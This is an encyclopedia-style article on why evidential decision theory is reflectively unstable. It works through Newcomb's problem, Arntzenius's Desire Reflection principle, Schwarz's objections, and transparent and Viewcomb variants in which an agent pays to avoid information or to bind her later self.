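# Reflective Instability of Evidential Decision Theory

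## Evidential decision theory and what it means for a theory to be reflectively stable

Evidential decision theory is one of the two main theories of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it judges each available act by how well things would probably stand if she learned that she had performed it, and picks the best one by that measure. An agent who follows its main rival, causal decision theory, instead judges each act by what it would bring about. The two theories lead to the same choice in most decisions, but they can lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause.

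The evidence an act provides depends on what the agent already knows. Someone who follows evidential decision theory can therefore sometimes foresee that tomorrow, with more information but the same theory, she will choose in a way she now thinks worse. She may then pay to avoid the information, or to bind herself to a choice before she receives it. This is the reflective instability of evidential decision theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces one case of it to a 1982 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Philosophers still disagree about how much it counts against the theory, partly because causal decision theory has similar problems.

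### Two ways to weigh outcomes

A student with an exam tomorrow reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would be better off having fun this evening than studying, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. In the textbook's version of the case, passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she has fun instead, while failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she has fun. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

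Evidential decision theory, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), applies this repair to every decision, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Causal decision theorists agree about the exam, but they count the higher chance of a pass in favor of studying only because studying helps to cause the pass. They would give no weight to a mere correlation between the two.

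Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that isolates this disagreement. Let K stand for a full description of the facts that the agent's act cannot influence, such as everything in the past. Let v(A, K) be the expected utility of doing A if K holds, a figure that already takes in whatever A does influence. Then, summing over every possible K:

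News value of A = Σ P(K | A) × v(A, K)

Causal value of A = Σ P(K) × v(A, K)

P(K | A) is the probability of K given A, meaning its probability among the possibilities in which the agent does A. P(K) is the probability of K without supposing any act. The two formulas differ only in which of these probabilities they use. In the exam case, the student influences whether they pass, so passing is included in v and both formulas treat it the same way. The name for the upper quantity comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that in 1978 they distinguished an act's news value from its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals.

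Isaacs and Levinstein think evidential decision theory is wrong, but they concede that there is a plain rationale for letting an act count as evidence about facts it cannot affect, odd as that can seem. They point out that someone working out how much utility she would get from doing A has reason to consider only possibilities in which she does A, and P(K | A) is how likely K is among those possibilities.

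### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which P(K | A) and P(K) differ is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this, and also that the predictor is correct for 90% of people who take one box and 90% of people who take both. Assume that she cares only about money and that her utility is linear in it.

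The unknown fact K is what the opaque box holds. The news values are:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher news value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A causal reasoner does not need the 90% figure. Let p be her probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box has a causal value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has a causal value $1,000 higher, so she takes both whatever the value of p.

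One-boxers can point out that people who take one box mostly leave with a million and people who take two mostly leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply, in the textbook's comparison, that business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. They also have an argument that bears more directly on stability, in which a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The evidential reasoner thus takes one box while knowing that a better-informed adviser would tell her to take both, and that she would take both herself if she had the adviser's information.

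The same structure can arise without a predictor. Suppose two prisoners think alike, and each is 80% confident that the other will do whatever she does. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets eight years. A prisoner expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years given that she stays silent, and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years given that she confesses. An evidential reasoner therefore stays silent, while a causal reasoner confesses because confessing would shorten her own sentence whatever her partner does.

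### Plans, forecasts and binding

Newcomb's problem involves one choice at one moment, whereas reflective stability concerns an agent's view of choices she has yet to make, and describing it requires some further terms. An example from Meacham (2010), *Binding and Its Consequences*, can illustrate all of them. A woman enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she will give way and drink if she goes in.

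Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her friends are at the bar tonight. She has a 90% chance of seeing what looks like their car outside if they are there, and a 10% chance if they are not. She walks past and sees the car. Her new probability that her friends are inside should be her old probability given the car, which is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Updating this way, by replacing each probability with its old probability given what one has learned, is called conditionalization.

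Before she set out, she could have chosen a policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to each thing she might see. One such policy is to go in if the car is there and walk home if it isn't. With two possible observations and two acts, she has four policies to choose from. Meacham works with the limiting case, a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face.

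Suppose an evening in the bar on soda is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 4, and an evening of drinking −20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts several approaches to such a choice. A naive chooser treats every path as open, so she goes to the bar hoping for the 10 and ends up with the −20. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will in fact do at each later point and picks the best of the remaining options, so she goes home and gets the 4. Some philosophers defend resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to her original plan even if she later prefers to abandon it. *Decision Theory* questions whether this makes sense if the later moment is a genuine choice. The evidential and causal reasoners discussed from here on are sophisticated, meaning that they follow their theory at every moment of choice and know that they will.

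A sophisticated chooser may still be able to get the 10. If she can arrange for the bartender to refuse her alcohol, she can go in safely, and the arrangement is worth up to 6 to her. This is binding, which means fixing a later choice in advance so that the later self cannot choose otherwise. Meacham distinguishes binding from having a will strong enough to carry out any plan. Binding, in the sense that matters here, is an extra option. Willpower would not help an agent who always follows her theory, because she would never carry out a plan that conflicts with it.

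### Three tests

An agent is reflectively stable when, by her current standard, she does not want to pay to change how her later self will decide or what that self will know. Frank Arntzenius formalizes a requirement of this kind as Weak Desire Reflection, under which learning evidence should not shift an act's desirability in a direction the agent can foresee.

An evidential reasoner judges policies, as well as single acts, by their present news value. Let π be the policy she expects to follow and π* the policy with the highest news value now. If π has the same news value as π*, she is content with what she expects to do. If π has a lower news value, the difference is the most she would pay to replace π with π*, at least when the payment itself is not evidence of anything.

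The woman at the bar has such a gap, and nobody would blame decision theory for it. Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to break their own rule, change their desires or lose information. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and knows she will forget this before she can bet on it, has good reason to commit to the bet now. The remaining agent will update by conditionalization, keep the same desires and always follow her theory. If she is still dissatisfied with her later choices, the source must be the theory or the situation.

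One way to test for that dissatisfaction is to ask whether she would pay to avoid free information. Free here means that the information costs nothing and is not unpleasant in itself, so a filmgoer who avoids spoilers does not count. Ordinarily more knowledge can only help, since the agent can always ignore it. But she has reason to refuse it if she expects to respond to it in a way she now disapproves of. Philosophers disagree about whether only evidential reasoners ever refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal decision theory, a 2024 paper by Nielsen shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, drawing on work by Patrick Maher, holds that causal reasoners too may refuse free evidence when looking at it is itself evidence about the world.

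A more direct test is whether she would pay to bind her later self. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an evidential reasoner who pays a dollar to remain ignorant, and they observe that she would rather have bound her later self. She pays for ignorance because she has no way to do that.

The broadest test is whether an agent would pay to be replaced by one who decides differently. Skyrms remarked in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision, to which the method can be applied. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure, and calls a theory "unstable under reflection" if it tells the agent to rewrite itself to stop using that theory. Meacham calls a theory that passes "self-recommending", and finds that neither evidential nor causal decision theory passes in every case, even with his exclusions. The replacement test needs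 some care, because an eccentric could make any theory fail it by paying a million dollars to anyone who gives that theory up. Such a failure would not be evidence against the theory. The informative failures are those in which payoffs depend on what agents do, or on what others predict they will do, and not on the name of the theory they hold.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats reflective instability as a defect, arguing that we would expect the correct theory to support its own use, but reports that some causal theorists, among them James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have similarly argued that agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations, and that this is not a fault in their rationality. Meacham answers that the agent does badly in the situation she is actually in, and that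 the fact that she would do well in another is little defence of her theory. His answer has force if some other theory would have served the same agent better in the same situation, but the charge against her theory looks unfair if no theory would have.

### Instability within a single choice

Philosophers also use "unstable" in another sense. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls a theory unstable if its advice changes as the agent changes her mind about which option she will choose. This can happen without new information about the world or a later decision. We will call this decision instability.

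In Gibbard and Harper's example, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and he knows that Death has already picked a city by predicting where he will be. Suppose the prediction is 90% reliable, he wants only to survive, and his probability of going to Aleppo is q. His probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. A causal reasoner leaning towards Aleppo, with q at 0.8, gives a 74% probability to Death being there and so prefers Damascus. As he shifts towards Damascus and q falls below one half, Aleppo looks better again. In Andy Egan's Psycho Button, a similar case, pressing a button is evidence that one should not have pressed it.

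For an evidential reasoner in this position, the chance of survival is 10% given Aleppo and 10% given Damascus, whatever the value of q, so his evaluation of the two acts does not change. Causal value uses P(K), which is an average of the P(K | A) weighted by how likely the agent thinks each act is, so it changes as those likelihoods change. News value uses P(K | A), which stays the same so long as growing surer of an act changes nothing else in the agent's beliefs. Jeffrey later proposed a version of the theory that also requires acts to be ratifiable, meaning that an act must still look best once the agent is sure he will perform it. Meacham notes, however, that this version can be unstable in the same way as causal decision theory.

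Standard evidential decision theory is stable in Gallow's sense, but this doesn't settle whether it is reflectively stable. P(K | A) does not change as an agent becomes more confident about what she will do, but it can change when she learns about K. In Newcomb's problem, once she has seen the million in the box, the probability that it is there is 1 conditional on either act, so taking both boxes has a news value $1,000 higher than taking one.

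## Why evidential preferences shift when information arrives

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner prefers one box now but knows that she would prefer both after looking inside, whatever she saw. In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Arntzenius (2008) makes this foreseeable reversal his main argument against evidential decision theory. His guiding idea, "Piaf's maxim", is that a rational person cannot foresee regretting her decision.

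### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius models his principle on one about belief that Bas van Fraassen proposed, which Arntzenius calls Belief Reflection. Your present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities you might later have for it, weighted by how likely you think you are to end up with each one. The woman outside the bar satisfies this principle. She is equally likely to see the car or not to see it. Seeing it would put her probability at 90% and not seeing it would put her probability at 10%, and the average is the 50% she started with. Anyone who expects to update by conditionalization satisfies Belief Reflection.

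Desire Reflection makes the same demand of desires:

Desirability of X now = expected value of the desirability of X later

Desirability measures how much the agent wants X, all things considered. For an evidential reasoner it is news value, and for a causal reasoner it is causal value. The principle allows tastes to change. Someone can like bananas better than oranges today and know that tomorrow she will like oranges better. But the principle forbids her to prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that same lunch.

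One might doubt that the strengths of today's and tomorrow's desires can be measured on a common scale. Arntzenius takes no side on this and requires only that the two sides of the equation be equal on some legitimate choice of scale. An agent who is certain to reverse her preference between two acts still violates this requirement, because rescaling can stretch or shift her later desires but cannot change their order. If she will rank the second act above the first whatever she learns, the second has the higher expected later desirability on every scale.

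He needs only a weaker version of the principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that conditionalizing on evidence should not by itself produce a violation. He offers two considerations in support.

A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave her poorer for nothing. Suppose a customer gets orange juice every morning by default. Today she would pay 10 cents to switch the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, and tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch it back. A merchant who sells her both switches takes 20 cents from her for the juice she was going to get anyway. Arntzenius admits that a customer who sees this coming can turn down the first trade. He still finds the foreseeable switch "deeply worrying", much as he does the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who can escape exploitation in the same way. A sophisticated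 chooser like this loses no money, but she doesn't get the coffee either, and today she would pay up to 10 cents to anyone who could make the coffee order irrevocable. The money pump therefore shows that she is reflectively unstable, but not whether that is a fault.

The other consideration applies directly to the weak form. Suppose a friend starts with the same probabilities and utilities as you and then learns something more. He can't tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you what to do. Arntzenius says that surely you should follow his advice. If your later self differs from you only in having learned more, she is in the same position as this friend. So you should trust her assessment of your acts, which means that the desirability you now assign to each act should equal what you expect hers to be.

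The last step of this argument assumes more than it appears to. If the friend would recommend the same act whatever he had learned, then trusting him means choosing that act. It doesn't obviously follow that you should average his possible valuations, and it doesn't follow that you should avoid every act a better-informed person would reject. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells, 2019) describes a choice among three boxes. The middle box holds $9. One of the other two holds $10 and the other is empty, but the agent doesn't know which. A friend who had looked inside would never recommend the middle box, but the agent should plainly take it.

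Weak Desire Reflection allows this choice, since the middle box is worth 9 now and 9 later, while each of the others is worth 5 now and 5 in expectation later. Piaf's maxim, taken literally, forbids it. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) distinguishes two readings of the maxim. On the stronger reading, you may not choose an act if you know that, with better evidence, you will rank some alternative above it. On the weaker reading, you may not choose an act if a particular alternative is already better in expectation, given what you expect to think later. Joyce holds that causal decision theorists should accept Weak Desire Reflection and, of the two readings, only the weaker. Newcomb's problem is a more serious difficulty for evidential reasoners than the three boxes are for anyone, because the same alternative, taking both boxes, looks better after either observation.

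### Mary's two rankings

Arntzenius works with smaller prizes. In his version of Newcomb's problem the agent is called Mary, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the second box holds $1. Mary thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, whichever choice she makes, and she cares only about dollars. The news values are:

One box: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9

Both boxes: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2

Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later a game-master will read it and pay her. In between, she sees what is in the boxes, by which time she no longer completely trusts her memory of what she typed. If the opaque box is empty, the news that she took one box is worth $0 and the news that she took both is worth $1. If it holds $10, the figures are $10 and $11. Whatever she sees, she will hope that she typed "both". She knew this before she looked, when one-boxing had an expected value of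 $9 and two-boxing had an expected value of $2.

Mary sees the contents only after choosing because Arntzenius wanted a case in which evidential and causal reasoners choose differently, and both would take two boxes if they saw the contents first. Since memory loss can cause violations of reflection on its own, he also suggests a variant without Mary's imperfect memory, in which she shares a bank account with Rosie and Rosie does the choosing. Mary is never sure what Rosie chose, and she learns only what the boxes contain. She hopes that Rosie took one box until she learns the contents, and then she hopes that Rosie took both.

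A critic could object that an act already performed has no expected utility. Arntzenius replies that Mary still has probabilities and utilities, so the usual formula yields a number, which one can think of as the value of news about the act. He adds that in some cases, such as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the information arrives before the act.

### The size of the shift

The arithmetic generalizes. Let D(A) be the news value of an act A, and let I stand for the possible observations, exactly one of which the agent will make. D(A & I) is the value of A given I, meaning the news value of doing A and observing I. News value is a weighted average over any way of dividing up the possibilities, a feature of Jeffrey's theory that *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out, so we may divide them up by what the agent will observe:

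D(A) = Σ P(I | A) × D(A & I)

If she observes I, she conditionalizes on it, and the news value of A becomes D(A & I). At present she gives probability P(I) to observing I. So:

Expected later value of A = Σ P(I) × D(A & I)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap between what the act is worth to her now and what she expects it to be worth to her later:

Gap = Σ [P(I | A) − P(I)] × D(A & I)

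Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Then the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. One-boxing is worth 9 to her now, and she expects it to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 after she looks. The formula gives the same difference, (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 0 = 4. Taking both boxes is worth 2 now and she expects it to be worth 6 after she looks, a difference of −4. So one-boxing is worth 7 more than taking both boxes now, but she expects it to be worth 1 less after she looks.

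Mary's confidence about her own choice affects how this swing of 8 divides between the two acts, but not its size. If her probability of one-boxing is q, the gap is 8(1 − q) for one-boxing and −8q for taking both. When she is nearly certain to one-box, the value of one-boxing hardly changes, while the value of taking both rises from 2 to an expected value of almost 10.

The gap is zero when the act is not evidence about what she will observe, because then P(I | A) equals P(I) for every I. This is true of many ordinary decisions. For example, someone deciding whether to pack an umbrella does not usually think that packing it is evidence of what the forecast will be. The gap is also zero when the observation would not change the act's value. It is positive when the act is evidence for observations under which the act has a high value, as one-boxing is evidence of a full box.

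A gap does not have to change anyone's choice. If the second box holds $9 instead of $1, the value of one-boxing still falls from $9 to an expected $5 when Mary looks, assuming she is evenly split beforehand about what she will do. But taking both boxes is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 = 10 dollars before she looks, so she prefers it from the start and will still prefer it whatever she sees. She can foresee the direction in which her dollar valuations will shift, but she has no reason to bind herself, because her later self will do what she now wants. The instability has practical consequences only when the shift is large enough to change the ranking of the acts.

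Joyce's diagnosis of evidential reasoning fits the formula. An evidential reasoner values each act from the standpoint of someone who is certain to perform it, so she values different acts from different standpoints. Mary values one-boxing as if she were 90% sure that the box is full, and taking both as if she were 10% sure. In the evenly split case, her actual probability is 50%, and she has to use it when she forecasts what she will see. Joyce regards the use of incompatible standpoints as the deep flaw in evidential decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein's rationale for using P(K | A) may justify the 90% and the 10%, but both still differ from the 50% she uses to forecast.

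### Why causal value passes the test

An observation could change an act's causal value, Σ P(K) × v(A, K), by changing the probability of K, the facts outside the agent's influence, or by changing v(A, K), what the act is worth given those facts. Suppose it can only do the first. Then the expected later causal value is

Σ over I of P(I) × [Σ over K of P(K | I) × v(A, K)] = Σ over K of P(K) × v(A, K)

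The two sides are equal because the average of P(K | I), weighted by P(I), is P(K), which is Belief Reflection again. The calculation doesn't use the probability of K given the act, which caused the trouble for news value. When Mary is evenly split about her choice, one-boxing has a causal value of 5 and taking both boxes has 6, and the expected values after she looks are also 5 and 6.

Those are the same figures that the evidential reasoner expected to end up with, and they match whenever an observation fully reveals K. In that case, we can replace I with K in the gap formula, which becomes Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] × v(A, K), the act's news value minus its causal value. So an evidential reasoner who is about to learn everything relevant that she can't influence expects that, on average, she will value her acts as a causal reasoner already does.

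The proof assumed that the observation does not change v(A, K). Arntzenius identifies two situations in which this assumption holds. In the simpler one, K is so detailed that K and the act together determine the outcome, so no information could change the act's value given K. In the other, the world is indeterministic, and even a full description of the past may leave the outcome to chance. Here he assumes that K and the act fix the chance of each outcome, that the agent knows these chances and sets her probabilities equal to them, and that her information concerns only the state of the world up to the time of the act. The last restriction is needed because information about later events could reveal how the chances turned out.

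The amount of detail in K also matters. If Mary treated "full" and "empty" as a single causal situation, one-boxing would be worth 9 in that situation and taking both would be worth 2. These are the evidential reasoner's values, and they would shift when she looked. Arntzenius concludes that anyone who accepts Weak Desire Reflection has a reason to divide causal situations finely, although his bets on baseball games, discussed later, convince him that not every fine division will do. Every causal decision theorist already separates "full" from "empty" in Newcomb's problem, so making that division is hardly adjusting the theory to pass his own test.

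Joyce's own formulation of causal decision theory evaluates an act without using K. It moves the probability of each world in which the agent doesn't perform the act to the most similar worlds in which she does. Arntzenius shows that this version also satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, as long as new information doesn't change how the probability moves.

The averaging identity is also the core of the usual proof of Good's theorem, the result that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The identity does not rule out every kind of regret for causal reasoners, and Arntzenius himself thinks they violate Piaf's maxim in cases like Psycho Button.

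### Schwarz's objection

In the blog post *Desire Reflection*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2008) argues that Arntzenius chose the wrong principle. Van Fraassen's idea also has a conditional form, in which your present probability for X should be x on the assumption that your later probability for X will be x. Schwarz constructs the matching principle for desire, in which A should be worth x to you now on the assumption that you will later value A at x.

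He shows that this follows from the conditional principle about belief, so long as changes of mind come from evidence and not from something like a head injury. If you assume that you will value A at x, you can infer that you will make one of the observations after which you would value A at x. A is worth x given each of these observations, so it is worth x given that you will make one of them. Mary meets this standard. She will value one-boxing at 10 if and only if she sees $10 in the opaque box, and she already values one-boxing together with that observation at 10.

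Arntzenius needs a stronger principle than the conditional form, one that requires the present value to equal the average of the possible later values, weighted by their present probabilities. For beliefs, this follows from the conditional form, because P(X) is the sum of P(X | I) × P(I). But the corresponding equation for the news value of an act A is false. The correct weights are P(I | A) rather than P(I), and this difference accounts for the entire gap between the present value and the average.

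Schwarz then argues that violating the averaging form can be perfectly rational, using a case without a predictor. Mary can buy a ticket that costs $1 and has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, she still has a 0.0001 chance of winning because of an administrative error. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she buys. Later, having forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. If she won, the news that she hadn't bought a ticket would be worth $1,000, and the news that she had, $999. If she lost, the figures are $0 and −$1. Either way she will hope that she didn't buy, and she could have predicted this beforehand. If she was confident that she would buy, she expected not buying to be worth about $500 to her later, though at the time it was worth 10 cents. Nobody thinks this makes it irrational to buy the ticket.

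This objection to averaging news values seems right. Evidential and causal reasoners both recommend buying the ticket, so it would be strange if an evidential reasoner were irrational for buying it. Whether causal value fails the same test depends on what the causal reasoner's description K includes. Suppose K includes whether she would win if she bought a ticket and whether she would win if she didn't. When she learns that she won, she becomes almost certain that a ticket would win and that she would have got nothing without one (assuming she had thought it reasonably likely that she would buy). So she is glad to have bought it. If K includes only the chances, she too comes to prefer not having bought, but Arntzenius's proof doesn't cover her case, because the result of the lottery is information about events after the act.

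Arntzenius's argument against evidential decision theory needs the averaging form, but Schwarz's lottery gives an evidential reasoner good reason to reject that form as a requirement on news values. She can accept the conditional form, which she satisfies, but this doesn't make her reflectively stable. The conditional form specifies how much one-boxing is worth given each thing she might see, and she can still prefer one box now and both boxes after every possible observation.

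### The evidentialist answer to the informed friend

The informed-friend argument withstands Schwarz's objection because it can be stated without averages. *Preference Reflection* (Schwarz 2021) restates it as the principle that if you prefer one act to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. We seem to rely on this principle when we follow a friend who would give the same advice whatever he had seen. An evidential reasoner violates it in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz finds the principle persuasive and thinks defenders of evidential decision theory need to explain what is wrong with it.

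Schwarz discusses the answer that Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of evidential decision theory, gives in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Part of the answer is that the principle fails for news values, which Ahmed illustrates with Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes this as a statistical phenomenon in which an association in a population can disappear or reverse when one divides the population into groups. Mary's problem has this structure. Imagine 100 people who take one box and 100 who take both, with the predictor right about 90 of each:

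| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 90 people get $10 | 10 people get $11 |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get $0 | 90 people get $1 |
| Average | $9 | $2 |

In each row, the people who take both boxes get $1 more, but they average $7 less overall because most of them are in the bottom row. News value depends on the overall averages, so a preference that holds in every row needn't hold for the whole population.

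Schwarz accepts all this but replies that he meant the principle to apply to the choiceworthiness of acts. If it fails for news value, he argues, then news value doesn't measure choiceworthiness. An evidential reasoner thinks news value does measure choiceworthiness, so she needs an argument against the principle that doesn't presuppose her theory.

Ahmed tries to give a case in which someone shouldn't do what a better-informed adviser would recommend. A soldier on the eve of battle can spend his money on armor or on drink. He believes that armor would greatly improve his chance of survival, which he values much more than drink, so he should buy the armor. Now suppose that before he decides, a time-traveler tells him whether he will survive. The armor is a waste of money if he is going to die, and he doesn't need it if he is going to live. According to Ahmed, he should buy the drink whichever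 he hears. If so, a soldier who hasn't met the time-traveler should buy armor even though a better-informed adviser would be certain to recommend drink. If we shouldn't always follow such an adviser, then an informed friend's advice to take both boxes is no longer a decisive objection to one-boxing.

Schwarz doesn't share the intuition. If the soldier hears that he will die and decides against armor, he should think it quite likely that armor would have stopped the attack that kills him, and he can hardly be content with that decision. Causal decision theory gives unstable advice here, because armor looks better the surer he is of going without it, and worse the surer he is of choosing it. If the soldier hears that he will live, Schwarz thinks either choice may be defensible, at least if he doesn't care about injuries. So it isn't true that he should prefer drink to armor whichever answer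 he hears, and the case is not a counterexample to the principle. Schwarz expects people's intuitions about the armor to divide as they do over Newcomb's problem, in which case the example won't convert anyone.

One could also protect the principle by applying it only to friends whose extra information is about facts the act can't influence. It would then cover a friend who knows what is in the opaque box, but not one who knows whether the soldier survives, since the act can influence his survival. This gives the verdicts a two-boxer wants in both cases, but an evidential reasoner will ask why causal influence should decide which friends to trust, when the two theories disagree about whether causal influence matters to choice. The restriction is natural for someone who already accepts causal decision theory, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept that theory.

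Spencer and Wells argue for two-boxing without appealing to a friend. They appeal instead to an act's actual value, which is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. An agent usually doesn't know which act has the highest actual value. In Newcomb's problem she does, and she would still know it if she became sure of her choice, so they conclude that she should take both boxes. Evidential reasoners can resist by denying that acts have objective values of this kind. They may have to, since Ahmed and Spencer (2020) argue in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* that the existence of such values is incompatible with evidential decision theory. Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to conclude from this, and one of them is inclined to give up objective values. Someone who gives them up can still agree that two boxes hold a dollar more than one, but she has to deny that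 this makes taking both the objectively better act.

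## Paying not to look: transparent Newcomb and the value of information

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing, whereas Arntzenius's Mary saw it only afterwards. The setup is otherwise the same as in the original problem. One box holds $1,000, and the other, the predictor's box, holds $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a prediction that is 90% reliable.

### Choosing with the contents in view

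An evidential reasoner takes both boxes whether she sees $1,000,000 or nothing in the predictor's box, because either way she leaves with $1,000 more than if she took only the predictor's box.

Her act is still evidence about the prediction. For example, if she takes both boxes when the predictor's box is full, she can infer that the predictor made a mistake. But the prediction mattered to her only because it determined the contents of the box, which she already knows. Her observation screens off her act from the contents, meaning that her act gives her no further evidence about them. This assumes she is sure that she is the real chooser and not a simulation the predictor is running. A causal reasoner also takes both boxes, for the same reason as when the box was closed.

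Since both kinds of reasoner take both boxes, 90% of them see an empty box and leave with $1,000, while the other 10% leave with $1,001,000, for an average of $101,000. People who took only the predictor's box, whatever they saw in it, would average $900,000, although one in ten of them would see an empty box, turn down the $1,000, and get nothing. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that evidential reasoners' wealth in the standard problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not carry over to this one.

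Greene reports that Arntzenius calls people who take one box here "insane". Greene thinks it is better to see them as running a different experiment. If we hold the contents fixed and vary the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory that people use and let the predictor respond, the people whose theory tells them to take one box end up richer. An evidential reasoner varies the act and holds fixed only the facts about which the act is no evidence. The contents can therefore vary when the box is closed, but not when it is open, because the reasoner can already see them.

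Many people who take one box in the standard problem therefore have a different reason from hers. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers among his undergraduates agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor put the million there.

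When the contents are visible, what the predictor predicts must be specified more carefully, because the agent's act can depend on what she sees, and what she sees depends on the prediction. Someone who would take one box if the predictor's box were full and both if it were empty will make either prediction come true. Someone who would do the reverse will make either prediction false, so no predictor could be 90% reliable about her. One solution is for the predictor to predict only what the agent would do if she saw a full box. Evidential and causal reasoners take both boxes whatever they see, so the choice between these versions doesn't affect how they fare.

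### A fee for ignorance

In Viewcomb, a case from Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor's box starts out closed, and the agent can either look inside for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has predicted only whether the agent will take one box or both. A causal reasoner looks and takes both. An evidential reasoner knows that she will also take both if she looks, but will take one if the box stays closed. Looking therefore has the same news value as taking both boxes in the standard problem, $101,000. Paying the fee has the news value of taking one box, $900,000, minus the fee. So she pays any fee below $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000. If the fee is just under $799,000, she has a 90% chance of ending up about $201,000 ahead and a 10% chance of finding the box empty and losing the fee.

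With a predictor of accuracy r, an evidential reasoner would pay up to (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 to keep the contents hidden. This maximum fee is $199,000 at 60% accuracy and $979,000 at 99%. It is positive whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold above which one-boxing has the higher news value in the standard problem. So any evidential reasoner who would take one box with the contents hidden would also pay something to keep them hidden.

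In Optional Newcomb, the version that Isaacs and Levinstein use, the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor also predicts whether she will pay, though the contents still depend only on whether it expected her to end up taking one box. The extra prediction makes clear that the predictor is reliable both about people who look and about people who pay, but it doesn't change the calculation.

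The evidential reasoner's refusal to look depends on the assumption that the predictor knew she would be allowed to. Suppose instead that the predictor didn't know this, and predicted only what she would do with a closed box. She knows that she would have taken one box, so she is 90% confident that it is full, whether or not she chooses to look. She should then look and take both boxes, which is worth 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000, or $1,000 more than taking one box without looking. In Viewcomb, she pays to avoid the information because looking leads her to take both boxes, and taking both boxes is evidence that the predictor's box is empty.

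With a $1 fee for not looking, evidential reasoners average $899,999 in Viewcomb and causal reasoners average $101,000. Wells rejects evidential decision theory but concedes that its followers end up richer. He doesn't think this supports the theory, because someone who looked and then took one box whatever they saw would end up a dollar richer than they do, and he considers that behavior plainly irrational. In his view, people who take one box do well because the predictor gives them better opportunities.

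The evidential reasoner in Viewcomb doesn't end up poor, so the objection to her is that she pays a fee she could apparently avoid. Whatever the box holds, she would get the same prize without the fee if she looked and then took one box. She agrees that this would be better, but she knows that she wouldn't take just one box after looking.

### Binding after the prediction

An evidential reasoner would therefore rather bind herself to take one box and then look than pay to stay ignorant. If binding is free, it has a news value of $900,000, while staying ignorant has a news value of $900,000 minus the fee. If she can't avoid seeing the contents, she will pay up to $799,000 to bind herself.

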